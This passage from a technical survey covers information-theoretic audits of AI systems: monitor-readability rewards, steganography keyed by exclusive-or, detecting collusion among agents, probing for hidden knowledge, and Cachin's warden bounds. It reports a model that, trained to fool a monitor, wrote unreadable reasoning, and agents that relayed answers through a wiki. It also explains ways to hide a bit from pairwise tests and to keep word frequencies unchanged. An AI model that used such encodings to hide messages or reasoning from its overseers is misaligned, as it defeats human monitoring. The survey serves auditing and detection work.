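The estimate was most useful as a warning sign when nobody was optimising it. While the model trained against the monitor, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together, and their rank correlation over training was 0.93 in coding and 0.87 in maths. When the estimate was itself a reward, the correlations dropped to 0.35 and 0.04. A model can also raise the estimate without explaining anything. In another experiment, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with the information reward.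 When told in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the model repeated the answer at least twice in 55% of its reasoning traces, compared with 4% under a standard prompt.

An experiment with simple equations separated information from readability most clearly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for solving equations while convincing the monitor that it would get them wrong. They then added the information reward and trained the model five times. In one run, the model wrote clear reasoning that did not fool the monitor. In three, it partly achieved both aims, for example by including mistakes in the reasoning and ignoring them in the answer. In the last, it wrote reasoning that the monitor could not follow, and the estimated mutual information was by far the highest.

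That run also solved few of the equations, so its high estimate shows only that the unreadable text predicted the model's answers, right or wrong, not that the model reasoned competently in code. The estimator could not detect the problem because it uses the model's own probabilities, and the model can use its own text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities instead, such as the monitor's. The estimate would then reflect what the monitor can use, although they expect it to be harder to calculate and to train on.

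## Total correlation and information visible only jointly

Encryption under a short key hides a message from readers who lack the computing power to break it. A dependence among three or more variables can escape even a reader with unlimited computing power if the reader can't see one of them. Total correlation covers such cases because it measures dependence among all the variables at once. But it also counts innocent dependence, such as dependence between agents that have read the same prompt.

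### A secret, a key and an output

In the first section's example of synergy, a model uses a random key bit K, shared with a confederate, to decide whether to flip a secret bit S. Its output C is the *exclusive or* of the two, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. If S and K are independent fair coin tosses, four combinations are possible, all equally likely:

| S | K | C |
|---|---|---|
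| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain each of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly once, so every pair of variables is independent and has zero mutual information. However, any two variables together determine the third, so the three have a joint entropy of only 2 bits. Each variable has 1 bit of entropy on its own, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

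More samples will not help an auditor who records S and C but not K, because the true value of I(S;C) is zero. If the auditor also records K, they can measure the conditional mutual information I(S;C|K), which is 1 bit. Perfectly secure steganography relies on a shared key in a similar way, and also makes the output look like ordinary text.

A model can spread the dependence over more variables. Suppose it encodes the secret bit in 19 choices between synonyms, such as "begin" or "start", by making the number of times it picks the second synonym even for 0 and odd for 1. Otherwise it chooses at random. The secret and the 19 choices are then 20 variables with a total correlation of 1 bit, but any 19 of them are mutually independent. An auditor who tests every group of up to 19 variables will find no dependence.

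A table of all 20 variables has 2²⁰ cells, or about a million, and each additional variable doubles that number. With 1,000 samples, the plug-in estimate of the joint entropy cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while the 20 separate entropies add up to almost 20 bits. The estimated total correlation is therefore at least about 10 bits, whether the true value is 1 bit or 0. For n independent fair bits, the large-sample formula gives a bias of (2ⁿ − n − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Keeping this bias below 0.01 bits takes about 290 samples for three variables, 73,000 for ten and 76 million for 20.

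As with the matching thousandth digits earlier, checking the right combination takes little computation, but finding it takes much more. Ten runs are enough to make a chance match unlikely (one in 1,024), but 19 choices have more than 500,000 subsets to search. A neural critic may not find the combination either. Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that when only a whole combination of variables is informative, small changes to a network's weights bring almost no improvement, so training has little to guide it.

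An auditor who can't see the key K may still be able to hold it constant. If the model derives K from the wording of the prompt, the auditor can repeat one prompt with different planted secrets. C then changes whenever S does, and the full bit becomes visible. If K depends on randomness in the model's sampling, the auditor must also fix the random seed. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found experimentally that a hidden message can survive in joint structure that simple probes miss, and that using less varied test prompts restored detection.

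### Three agents and one prompt

Suppose three agents read the same prompt, which contains a random bit, and each repeats that bit. Each output has 1 bit of entropy, and the three together also have 1 bit, so the total correlation is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. This is twice the total correlation of the secret, key and output, although the agents have not colluded or communicated.

*Conditional total correlation* removes this effect by conditioning every entropy on the prompt P:

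TC(X₁; …; Xₙ | P) = H(X₁|P) + … + H(Xₙ|P) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ|P)

Given the prompt, the agents' outputs are certain, so every term is zero. Li, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to brain regions in *Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation*. They say that a common factor explains the dependence among variables if their total correlation is zero given that factor. The amount it explains is the sum of its mutual information with each variable, minus its mutual information with all of them together. For the three agents, the prompt explains 3 − 1 = 2 bits, which is all of their total correlation.

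This requires a record of everything the agents share that varies between runs, including search results, feedback and the time of day. Their common training is the same in every run, so it creates no dependence by itself, but it makes them respond alike to anything else they share. If prompts never repeat, the auditor also faces the earlier problem of testing conditional independence.

Conditioning on the wrong variable can create dependence. Suppose two agents guess numbers independently, and the auditor examines only the runs in which the guesses add up to 50. In those runs each guess determines the other, so the agents appear perfectly coordinated. The auditor should condition on the agents' inputs, not their outputs.

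### Synergy minus redundancy

*Interaction information* distinguishes the two examples by measuring how the dependence between two variables changes when a third becomes known:

I(X;Y;Z) = I(X;Y|Z) − I(X;Y)

Interaction information does not depend on the order of the variables. It is 1 − 0 = +1 bit for the secret, key and output in the exclusive-or example, and 0 − 1 = −1 bit for the three agents. Some authors define it with the opposite sign, so an auditor should first use the exclusive-or example to check the sign convention of any formula or software.

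*Partial information decomposition*, which Riedl and Rosas recommend for studying groups of agents, explains the sign of the interaction information. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: what only the first source carries; what only the second carries; *redundancy*, which either source provides alone; and synergy, which requires both. On its own, the second source provides its unique part plus the redundancy. Once the first source is known, the second adds its unique part plus the synergy. Subtracting the former amount from the latter gives the interaction information, which therefore equals synergy minus redundancy.

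Because it is a difference, the two can cancel out. Give each of three variables two bits, with the first bits following the exclusive-or pattern and the second bits all copying one shared bit:

| Variables | Total correlation | Mutual information of each pair | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, key and output | 1 bit | 0 bits | +1 bit |
| Three agents repeating a shared bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | −1 bit |
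| Both patterns at once | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the last row, an interaction information of zero hides a full bit of synergy.

The decomposition has four unknown parts and only three equations, so measuring synergy on its own requires a further choice. Suppose the target is 1 only if two fair random bits are both 1. The bits together carry 0.81 bits about the target and each alone carries 0.31 bits, so the interaction information is 0.19 bits. One common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two separate amounts, which makes the synergy 0.5 bits. Another definition, which Riedl and Rosas work through, counts only what someone could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either bit alone. The most informative such fact is whether the two bits match, which gives a synergy of 0.31 bits.

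The number of parts also grows so quickly that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources. Researchers often use the *O-information* instead. It extends the balance of synergy and redundancy to larger groups but reverses the sign, so positive values mean more redundancy than synergy. Riedl and Rosas advise reporting total correlation alongside it, because a fall in redundancy can otherwise look like a rise in synergy.

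### Estimating total correlation as a chain

When the variables are continuous or have many values, an auditor can build an estimate of total correlation from estimates of mutual information. Cheng, Hao and Carin (2020), in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds*, use the identity

TC(X₁; …; Xₙ) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁,X₂;X₃) + … + I(X₁,…,Xₙ₋₁;Xₙ)

Each new variable adds its own entropy to the sum of separate entropies, but only its conditional entropy, given the earlier variables, to the joint entropy. Total correlation therefore grows by the new variable's mutual information with the earlier ones. For the secret, key and output, the second and third variables add 0 and 1, and for the three agents they add 1 each. The auditor can also split the variables into two halves, estimate the mutual information between the halves, and repeat this within each half.

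Cheng and colleagues tested both methods on four correlated Gaussian variables with a total correlation of 2 to 10 nats, using batches of 64 samples. Versions built on MINE and InfoNCE underestimated the total correlation and were more accurate with halves than with a chain. A version built on CLUB, an estimator designed as an upper bound, overestimated it. This result is not enough to justify using CLUB to rule out concealment, because CLUB has to learn a conditional distribution, and if the fit is poor, its estimate may no longer be an upper bound.

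Chen (2023), in *Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds*, repeated the test with true values from 1 to 10 and many random patterns of correlation. The errors and variance of all four estimators grew with the true value. Chen blames the decomposition, arguing that some of its terms are not true mutual information, but the identity above is exact. The estimators are a more likely cause, since InfoNCE cannot exceed ln 64, or 4.2 nats, on any one term, and MINE's variance grows exponentially with the information. Chen's printed formula for the true value also lacks a factor of one half that Cheng and colleagues include. If the experiments used the formula as printed, even a perfect estimator would have shown errors that grew with the stated value.

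Chen also trained a network to correct the estimates, which greatly reduced the errors on similar Gaussian data. An auditor has no comparable set of real agents with known total correlation to train such a network on.

The logarithmic limit on distribution-free lower bounds also applies to total correlation. Total correlation equals mutual information for two variables, and adding constant variables does not change it. A rule that certified large total correlations from few samples would therefore do the same for mutual information, which McAllester and Stratos proved impossible. When all n variables vary, the limit is roughly n − 1 times as high, because total correlation cannot exceed the sum of the variables' separate entropies excluding the largest, and N samples are enough to certify only about 2 ln N + 5 nats of each. This limit still grows only logarithmically with the number of samples,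 and for ten agents and 1,000 runs it is around 240 bits.

### Measuring coordination among agents

The shared-prompt problem is easy to reproduce in real networks. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, trained twelve small networks with no contact between them, each to imitate a fixed rule for one of three groups. Networks in the same group ended up agreeing 98.4% of the time. When all twelve received the same inputs, the mutual information between their activations showed three clear groups. When each received its own random inputs, the groups disappeared. In the best division the method could find, the average mutual information within its parts was only 1.01 times the average between them.

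The true value in the second test had to be zero, because each network computed its activations from an independent input. The test confirms that shared inputs can look like a coalition, but not that the method can find a real one. Berg and colleagues' main positive result doesn't show this either. They rewarded networks for matching others in their group, and the estimates separated the groups cleanly in four of five runs. But the members of each group also received the same target as an input, which could separate the groups by itself. The method also compares agents only two at a time, so it would miss an exclusive-or code.

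The shared input can be an instruction. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) examined probes that seemed almost perfect at detecting secret collusion between language-model agents. In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the instruction and refused it. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a published type of probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 after they removed the instruction from the agents' context. They then gave agents identical prompts, let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on those choices. This probe scored 0.73 without the instruction in context, so the activations carry some information about the decision itself.

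*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy between agents that could not communicate. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: a plain prompt, a prompt that gave each agent a persona, and a prompt that gave each agent a persona and also told it to think about what the others might do.

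Riedl mainly measured synergy, the information about two agents' next guesses that is available only from their current guesses taken together. He sorted the guesses into "high" and "low" to limit bias and took the median synergy over all pairs in a group. For the null distribution, he shuffled short blocks of rounds 200 times, keeping guesses from the same round together. About 32% of groups had significant synergy at the 5% level.

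This null distribution shows what happens when the order of the rounds doesn't matter. But the order also matters to agents that ignore one another and simply respond to the same feedback. Riedl therefore removed each agent's trend over time and, in a stricter version, compared the groups with simulated agents that each carried out their own binary search. With guesses sorted into three classes instead of two, the choice of baseline reversed the result:

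| Prompt | p-value, time trend removed | p-value, compared with independent searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the stricter baseline more informative and concludes that only the third prompt produced real complementarity between agents. The argument for that baseline is sound, but a p-value of 0.025 from one of many versions of the analysis is modest evidence.

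A second test measured the information that the group's error carried about its next error, then subtracted the information that each agent's guess carried about that next error. A positive result indicates synergy, but information shared by several agents is subtracted once for each of them. If the current error and all ten guesses each predicted the same 1 bit, the result would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits. Only 3.5% of groups passed this test at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the pooled p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. The evidence therefore comes from a slight shift across many groups, and an auditor could not use the test to tell whether a particular group had synergy.

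The clearest effect of the third prompt was closer to redundancy than to synergy. It was the only prompt under which the current guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), and they predicted it no better than the best pair among them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Riedl also notes that measuring synergy in pairs will miss synergy that involves more agents.

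A badly built null distribution can produce false evidence of collusion even when agents really are cooperating. In 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board to share answers to research tasks. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would predict. He counted pairs of edits and shuffled the agents' names to obtain the null distribution.

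The first analysis gave a p-value of about 0.0005, but the result would have been significant whatever the agents had done. Murtuza had already used the true names to discard pairs of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, and shuffling the names could only lower that number. He noticed the error because the count of pairs from different agents equalled the total number of pairs.

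In the corrected analysis, Murtuza chose the pairs without looking at the names and excluded a few pages that almost every visitor edited, such as the front page. Including eight of those pages would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. The two edits came from different agents in 88.6% of pairs, significantly fewer than under shuffling (p = 0.001), because agents often edited the same page several times in a row. The timing of the edits mostly reflected agents working alone, although the text plainly showed cooperation. About 4,300 edits, nearly a third of the total, contained vocabulary that the agents used to relay messages, such as "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed".

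## Claims that a model knows more than it says

An auditor who says that a model knows an answer it does not give claims that the information is present in the model, that the model can use it, and that the model withholds it. Most of the evidence comes from probes, and a successful probe supports only the first claim. Even that claim may be trivial, because activations keep the whole prompt and so contain any information the prompt determines.

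### What the probe learns for itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and a small neural network tagged 97.3%. To see how much the probes could have learned on their own, Hewitt and Liang built a *control task* in which every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

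The linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags and the neural probe scored 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its *selectivity*. It is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural one, so the neural probe's 97.3% on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score. Cutting the neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

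Control tasks can mislead too. Pimentel and colleagues object that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas the control task gives it one tag everywhere. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so the task is a poor stand-in for real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that steers a language model with a learned prompt, and reports that the probe scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

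A control works best when it targets the shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's chain of thought will let it recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper's control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

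*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first portion using log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits per tag, because there are 45 possible tags. Both then train the same probe on that portion. In the next portion, a tag to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the tags. The total is shorter when the probe picks up a regularity early than when it has to memorise tags word by word.

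| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, real tags | Description length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take 75% more bits to send. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, while the description lengths differ by a factor of five. Voita and Titov also found that description length stayed stable when they changed the size of the probe, but accuracy did not.

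This is the clearest case of an information measure beating ordinary probe accuracy, and the measure is description length rather than mutual information. The two are related, because the activations cannot shorten the description of the tags, on average, by more than their mutual information with the tags. But mutual information could not have distinguished real tags from random ones. A word completely determines its random tag, and the activations identify the word, so they carry all the information there is about the random tags. Description length separates the two cases because it takes into account how hard the information is to extract, much as usable information does. Neither description length nor selectivity shows whether ELMo uses information about parts of speech.

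### From readable to usable

To test whether a model can use a fact, researchers have to change its activations or its prompt and see how the answer is affected. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) did both in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, using eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and 500 factual questions per model. When a model favoured a wrong first word, they checked whether the right one could be read from its middle layers.

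A trained probe could pick out the right word from similar wrong ones in 27–31% of these failures, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels. Two other methods, which translate middle-layer activations into word predictions, gave rates of 23–42% and 33–43%. The overall rates are similar, but all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of the failures. Which facts count as "known but unsaid" depends heavily on the method used to read the activations, so Ruscio and Thompson avoid the word "knowledge".

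They then edited the final activations to strengthen the right word as much as in a typical correct answer. The model now favoured the right word in 83–92% of failures. But the edit itself supplies the answer, so this is not strong evidence that the model had it all along. The edit worked just as readily on failures where no probe could read the right word. When two failures had started equally far from success, the one where a probe could read the right word was *less* likely to recover, by 7 to 16 points, in all eight models. The edit usually fixed the first word, but the full answer was right in only 30–38% of cases.

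Two other experiments give better evidence that the model uses the readable answer. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction that carried this answer, the right word's score fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points relative to its rival's. Removing a random direction lowered it by less than 0.1. They caution that some of the data behind this test still need checking. In the other experiment, they found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, and copied late activations from the successful run into the failing one. This restored the right first word in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the activations came from a different question.

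The second experiment is also in tension with the claim of hidden knowledge, because its evidence that the model can use the fact is that the model stated it when the question was formatted differently. Whether a model withholds information depends on which prompts are tried, and an auditor who tries more of them may find that nothing was hidden.

### Answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts

Gekhman and colleagues compared how well a model's activations and its outputs rank many candidate answers, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single answer. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. A scoring method's result for a question is the fraction of pairs, each with one right and one wrong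 answer, in which it scores the right answer higher.

The internal method is a linear probe trained on other questions. The external methods are the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two right candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer had the higher probability in three of them. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked the right answer higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

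The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. It outperformed the best external method by an average of 40% in relative terms, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. If an answer never appears in 1,000 samples, its probability per sample is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

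The probe probably did not succeed by favouring unlikely answers, because its correct training examples were the model's own top choices and the wrong ones came from more random sampling. The discovery has limited practical value. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21% to 24%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

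The definition requires the internal score to beat *every* external one, but the paper tests only three. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, while the external scores had no training, so part of the 40% gap may come from training. An auditor could check this by training a scorer on the output probabilities with the same labels. The way the model is asked also matters. Asking for "True" outperformed both other external methods everywhere and accounts for Llama's small gap. A better way of asking might narrow the gap further.

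The same caution applies to a related result. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers in 50 examples, then scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. On science questions, these scores beat the output probabilities of three small models by 10 to 22 points.

The size of this advantage depends on how the researchers measured the outputs. They scored each option by the probability of its text, and the three small models got only 35–44% of the science questions right this way. The models might do better if asked for the letter of the right option, so the advantage does not establish that the activations contain anything the outputs could not express.

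The direction's advantage was largest on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where it scored 72–81% and output probabilities scored 29–40%. But a direction learned from science questions failed on TruthfulQA, so the researchers had to use examples from TruthfulQA itself. The direction may have picked up the wording of the true answers in that test instead of their truth.

### What any reader of the question can tell

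If a probe on Gemma's activations predicts whether Gemma will answer a question correctly, it may be picking up a private signal that Gemma's memory search succeeded, or it may be picking up that the question is easy. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations by giving the same question to a different model and training a probe on that model's activations to predict whether Gemma will be right.

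One study compared how well a model's own activations and those of other models predict whether it will answer correctly. It used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. On the full test sets, another model's activations generally predicted a model's success about as well as its own did. Gemma was a partial exception on factual questions, but its activations were also the best at predicting the other models' success, which suggests that they simply represent questions better.

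The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so signs that an outside model would answer correctly could also predict whether the target would. To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where exactly one of the two models was right, without retraining the probes. A model's own activations now had an advantage over the outside model's on all three factual sets, but not in mathematics. The factual advantage was near zero in early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it comes from retrieving facts.

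The reported advantage of about 5% means that the model's own activations close about 5% of the gap between the best outside model's ranking score and a perfect score. In a version of the test that also included a larger Qwen model, Gemma's activations beat the best outside model's by 0.034 on one factual set, closing 6.8% of the gap. These figures imply scores of about 0.53 and 0.50, where 0.5 is chance. On the full set, both scores were around 0.73 to 0.75, so almost everything that made Gemma's success predictable was available from outside Gemma.

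Selecting disagreements also handicaps the outside probe. Suppose Llama's activations reveal whether Llama will succeed. A probe trained on them to predict Gemma's success learns to rely on this signal, because the two models usually succeed together. But when exactly one of them is right, Llama's success means Gemma's failure, so the signal always favors the wrong prediction. Some of Gemma's apparent advantage could then come from Llama's private information. Some model would still have private information, but the gap doesn't measure how much of it is Gemma's.

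Much of the public signal is just familiarity with the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to names and nouns, the probes kept 54–75% of their advantage over chance on the factual sets. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a simpler control. Activations predicted whether an answer was correct at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt such as its subject category, a difference within the noise. On obscure items they did worse. The paper points out that a model has to represent its own decision to refuse or to make something up, but does not have to represent whether its answer is correct.

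Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, offer an explanation for why truth probes can appear to work and still fail. They distinguish false answers with no basis in what the model has learned from false answers based on strong but misleading associations. Probes can detect the first kind because activations reflect whether the model is recalling something. Activations for the second kind largely overlap with those for correct answers. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, only partly confirmed earlier results on truth probes and found that those results carried over poorly to model-generated statements.

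None of this directly refutes Gekhman and colleagues. Their probe uses a candidate answer together with the question, while Ashuach and colleagues predict success from the question alone. Another model's activations might rank the Volvo answers just as well because that model also knows about buses, but this would not show that Gemma lacks the knowledge. The right control is a model that is given the question and the candidates but has had no chance to learn the fact. If its activations rank the answers equally well, the information came from the wording or from general plausibility. Any reader of the question could work that out, so it is not hidden knowledge, even if a probe can recover it perfectly.

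### Models trained to keep a secret

When researchers train a model to keep a secret, they know exactly what it is hiding. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeper:

- A model that gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- A model that follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but will not reveal it.
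- A model that has learned from training that its user is a woman, or a man, and answers accordingly but denies knowing.

Each model did about as well on tasks that required the secret as the original model did with the secret in its prompt. The information is therefore present and usable, but direct questions usually don't elicit it. A smaller language model then acted as the auditor, using various tools to try to guess the secret.

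When the secret-keeper was answering ordinary requests, tools that read its activations improved the auditor's guesses. These included the *logit lens*, which shows what word a middle layer would predict, and *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into more interpretable features. Applying the same tools to the original model did not improve the guesses, except slightly for the encoded instruction, which that model could already partly decode, so the improvement did not come only from clues in the prompt.

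When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the most effective method was *prefilling*, which needs no access to activations. The auditor wrote the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Prefilling, or a variant in which the model completed the user's side of the conversation, revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Activation tools helped less, because a model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret. Almost every method did poorly on the secret word, although prefilling worked notably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

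The way such models are trained can make activation tools look more effective than they are. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes an earlier secret-word model. While the model gave hints about the word "smile", the logit lens showed a clear peak for that word in layers 30 to 37. In a first draft of their own study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated text.

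A more natural test uses Qwen3 models, which have correct knowledge about politically sensitive topics but were trained to conceal it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that the best ways to obtain the facts were prefilling, showing the model examples of answered questions, and fine-tuning it for honesty. Asking a language model to classify the answers detected false ones nearly as well as possible, and probes on activations gave comparable results with less computation.

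Cywiński and colleagues did not estimate mutual information, and doing so probably would not have helped. A secret word never changes within one model, so it has zero entropy and its mutual information with anything is zero. An auditor could treat the secret as random only by comparing many models, each trained on a randomly chosen word. The sample size would then be the number of models, not the number of prompts. With only one "female" and one "male" model, a probe could perfectly separate their activations using any accidental difference between the two training runs.

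The encoded instruction varies from prompt to prompt, but it is part of the prompt, so the activations of both the original and the trained model carry all the information about it. Only a measure of how easily a given decoder can extract the instruction could distinguish the two models, and a simple probe already provides that.

### Facts that a model should have forgotten

*Unlearning* is the attempt to remove particular facts from a trained model, for example to protect someone's privacy. An auditor then wants to know whether the facts are gone or the model has only stopped outputting them. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier results suggesting that a fine-tuned model may still encode a fact it can no longer recall. A measure of information in the activations seems well suited to the auditor's question because it doesn't depend on the model's output.

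As with secrets, a single fact has no entropy, so the auditor needs many facts of the same kind. With real facts, the activations will also contain clues from the question. A person's name often suggests a nationality, so a probe could predict birthplaces better than chance even from a model that was never trained on text about those people. The auditor should therefore compare the unlearned model with one trained without the data, and count only the amount by which the unlearned model's result is higher.

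Planted secrets provide a cleaner test. For example, an auditor could invent 2,000 people, assign each one of 16 cities at random, and include these facts in the training data. After unlearning, the auditor trains a probe on the activations for 1,000 of the names and tests it on the other 1,000. The names contain no clue to the cities, so if the model retained nothing, the probe would be right about 1 time in 16, or 6%. If the probe is right 30% of the time, Fano's inequality implies that the activations carry at least 0.38 bits of information about each person's city, out of a possible 4, before allowing for sampling error. Shuffling the cities among the test names gives the null distribution for the probe's accuracy.

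A positive result here could not come from the question or from information in other models, but it would not show that the unlearned model can use the facts. To show that, the auditor would have to get the model to use them, for instance by prefilling answers or by retraining it on some people's cities and checking whether it also recovers the others'. A null result is harder to interpret. The probe detects only patterns that hold across people, so it will miss facts that the model stores differently for each name. Prompting could still elicit those facts, so the auditor should try it even when the probe finds nothing.

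## Claims that text carries a hidden message

An auditor without access to the hidden message can compare a suspect text with innocent text, as the first section explained. A skilled sender can defeat that comparison completely, even when the auditor knows exactly what innocent text looks like. More recent methods therefore examine what the text enables a reader to do, or what happens inside the model that writes it.

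### The warden's error rates

The standard setting is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in the 1980s. Alice and Bob are planning an escape, and a warden, Eve, reads everything they send each other. If she detects any sign of a hidden message, she will move them to a stricter prison. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats her task as a choice between two explanations for what she reads: it came either from the distribution of innocent text, C, or from that of message-bearing text, S. Eve may know everything about the scheme except the key that Alice and Bob share. Cachin calls the scheme ε-secure if

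D(C‖S) ≤ ε

Let α be the probability that Eve accuses Alice over an innocent text, and β the probability that she misses a hidden message. Her verdict is a yes or no computed from the text, and processing cannot increase KL divergence. The divergence between her verdicts on the two kinds of text is therefore at most ε too:

α log (α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log ((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε

Suppose ε is 0.01 bits. If Eve must never accuse an innocent prisoner, then α is zero and the inequality reduces to β ≥ 2^(−ε), so she misses at least 99.3% of hidden messages. If she accepts a false accusation rate of 5% (α = 0.05), she catches at most 8% of hidden messages. These limits hold for any statistic she could compute from a single text, including the output of a neural network.

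Eve can detect hidden messages more reliably when she has more texts, because the divergences of independent texts add up. To bring both error rates down to 5%, she needs a total divergence of at least 3.8 bits, which takes more than 380 texts at 0.01 bits each. A small ε therefore protects an occasional message better than a long correspondence.

These limits describe the best Eve can do when she knows both distributions. Cachin warns that his model's usefulness depends on how accurately it describes real innocent text. If innocent text consisted of random bits, Alice could encrypt her message with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, and be perfectly secure by his definition, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

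### Zero divergence

Suppose a model with no hidden message to send chooses "begin" 70% of the time and "start" 30% of the time. A crude code might use "begin" for each 0 in an encrypted message and "start" for each 1. Encrypted bits look like fair coin tosses, so the proportions would shift to half and half, a divergence of 0.12 bits per choice. By Cachin's inequality, an auditor who knows the 70% figure needs at least 33 choices to get the rates of false alarms and missed messages both down to 5%. An auditor who simply counts the words needs about 60 choices.

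A more careful sender keeps the original proportions:

| | "begin" | "start" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message bit is 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Message bit is 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

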